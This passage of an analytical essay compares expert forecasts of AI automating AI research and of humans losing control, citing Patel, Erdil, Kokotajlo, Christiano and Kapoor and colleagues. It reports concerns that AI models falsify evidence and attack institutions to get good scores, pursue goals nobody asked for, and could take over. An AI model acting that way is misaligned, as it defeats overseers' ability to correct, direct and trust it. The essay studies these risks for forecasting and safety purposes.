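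These three measures would provide only limited human direction, since they would be set once and applied to thousands of experiments. They also measure only ability, so a model could do well on all three and still be dishonest. If people steered a research loop by these measures alone, it might produce ever more capable systems without anyone checking what else those systems were aiming for.

Patel also reports Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This is evidence that people are approving less of the work, but weaker evidence that they have stopped choosing its purpose, since a manager can lead a project that someone else commissioned.

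Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in which Patel worries about a population of separate AI agents that vastly outmatches humanity. Patel thinks a takeover is "very plausible" if these AIs are still as willing as today's models to falsify evidence and attack institutions to get a good score. Whether they will be that willing depends partly on whether developers can remove cheating habits that models have already learned from flawed scoring.

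### A longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly over whether a software-only explosion could fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could. Whitfill and Wu's estimates fell on both sides of the threshold, which gives some support to that caution.

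A later date would give people more time to study AI systems and decide which steps need approval. Erdil's forecast does not cover whether people will still insist on approving any steps once AI can do all the work.

Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. This could matter more than the dates. The chance of a superhuman separate agent by 2029 is

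P(superhuman AI) × P(goals of its own, given superhuman AI).

If the two men put the first factor at 50% and 20%, and both put the second at 50%, their estimates of the danger are 25% and 10%. If the first man instead put the second factor at 80% and the other put it at 10% (these two figures are invented), their estimates would be 40% and 2%. The same disagreement about dates would then lead to a twentyfold disagreement about the danger.

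Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He describes alignment as making a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as saying that loss of control is "quite likely" at some point in a rapid explosion. He therefore treats keeping superintelligence under human direction as an unsolved problem.

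### People and institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly. They also expect it to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who want existing institutions to stay as they are.

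Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, rather than concluding that cures must be slow. On this view, people can redesign how humans approve new drugs, so approval need not be either a fixed delay or a formality.

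Some researchers take recursive self-improvement seriously but think forecasters rely too heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones, and cite two research papers by AI agents that expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat this test regularly with better models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

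*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a position close to the view that AI will resemble today's computers. But slow adoption of AI in hospitals and courts is no evidence about what happens inside a laboratory. An AI could take over a company's research in a year while doctors spent ten years adopting the company's earlier products. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this by calling for many kinds of defence, not just alignment, so that society could cope better if some systems behaved badly.

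| Forecast | Direction | Approval | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | People and institutions shape how society uses AI | Institutions keep it but reform it | They want defences that work even if alignment fails |
| Lifland and colleagues | People may lose it soon after AI takes over research | It adds little once AI chooses experiments better | A serious danger unless companies slow down |
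| Patel | People can supply measurable goals | Little of it in AI research | Very plausible if present misbehaviour continues |
| Erdil | The date leaves this open | There is more time for it before full automation | Less worried than Kokotajlo |

### How far to trust the experts

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a good deal since it published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. By the end of that year, the group had delayed its date for superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed, but three months later the forecasts changed sharply. The milestones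 differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable.

The group deserves credit for publishing these revisions, which show how much a forecast can depend on one new measurement. The revisions are all limited, though, because the evidence behind them (time horizons, revenue, the speed of research) is about what AI can do, not its goals.

Experts have forecast more accurately where they had a trend to extend. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed assumed that time horizons would double every four months and guessed that 40 hours was about five doublings away, which points to the spring of 2027. Based on METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would reach 40 hours around January. The forecast was good, though the tasks have changed since. There is no similar trend data on how often AI systems pursue something nobody asked for.

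Researchers at AI laboratories can see unreleased models and know who really chooses the experiments. But some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that strong believers often join laboratories. Academics face different pressures, and one said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Neither group has seen a system that does all of a laboratory's research, so they have little direct evidence about what goals such a system would have.

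Forecasters don't always mean the same thing by losing control. After Lifland wrote of being very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events that people could be predicting, including when AI runs AI research without people, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

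A survey question about when AI will do all of a company's research doesn't measure how much control forecasters expect humans to have over it. A survey could also ask who would decide what the research was for, whether anyone would have to approve each new model before it began work on the next, and whether the AIs would pursue anything the company hadn't asked for. Two researchers might both expect AI to do all the research in 2030, with no one having to approve each model, but disagree about the rest. One might expect the company to decide what the research is for and the AIs to pursue nothing else, while the other might expect the company to decide only at first and the AIs to pursue things it hadn't asked for.
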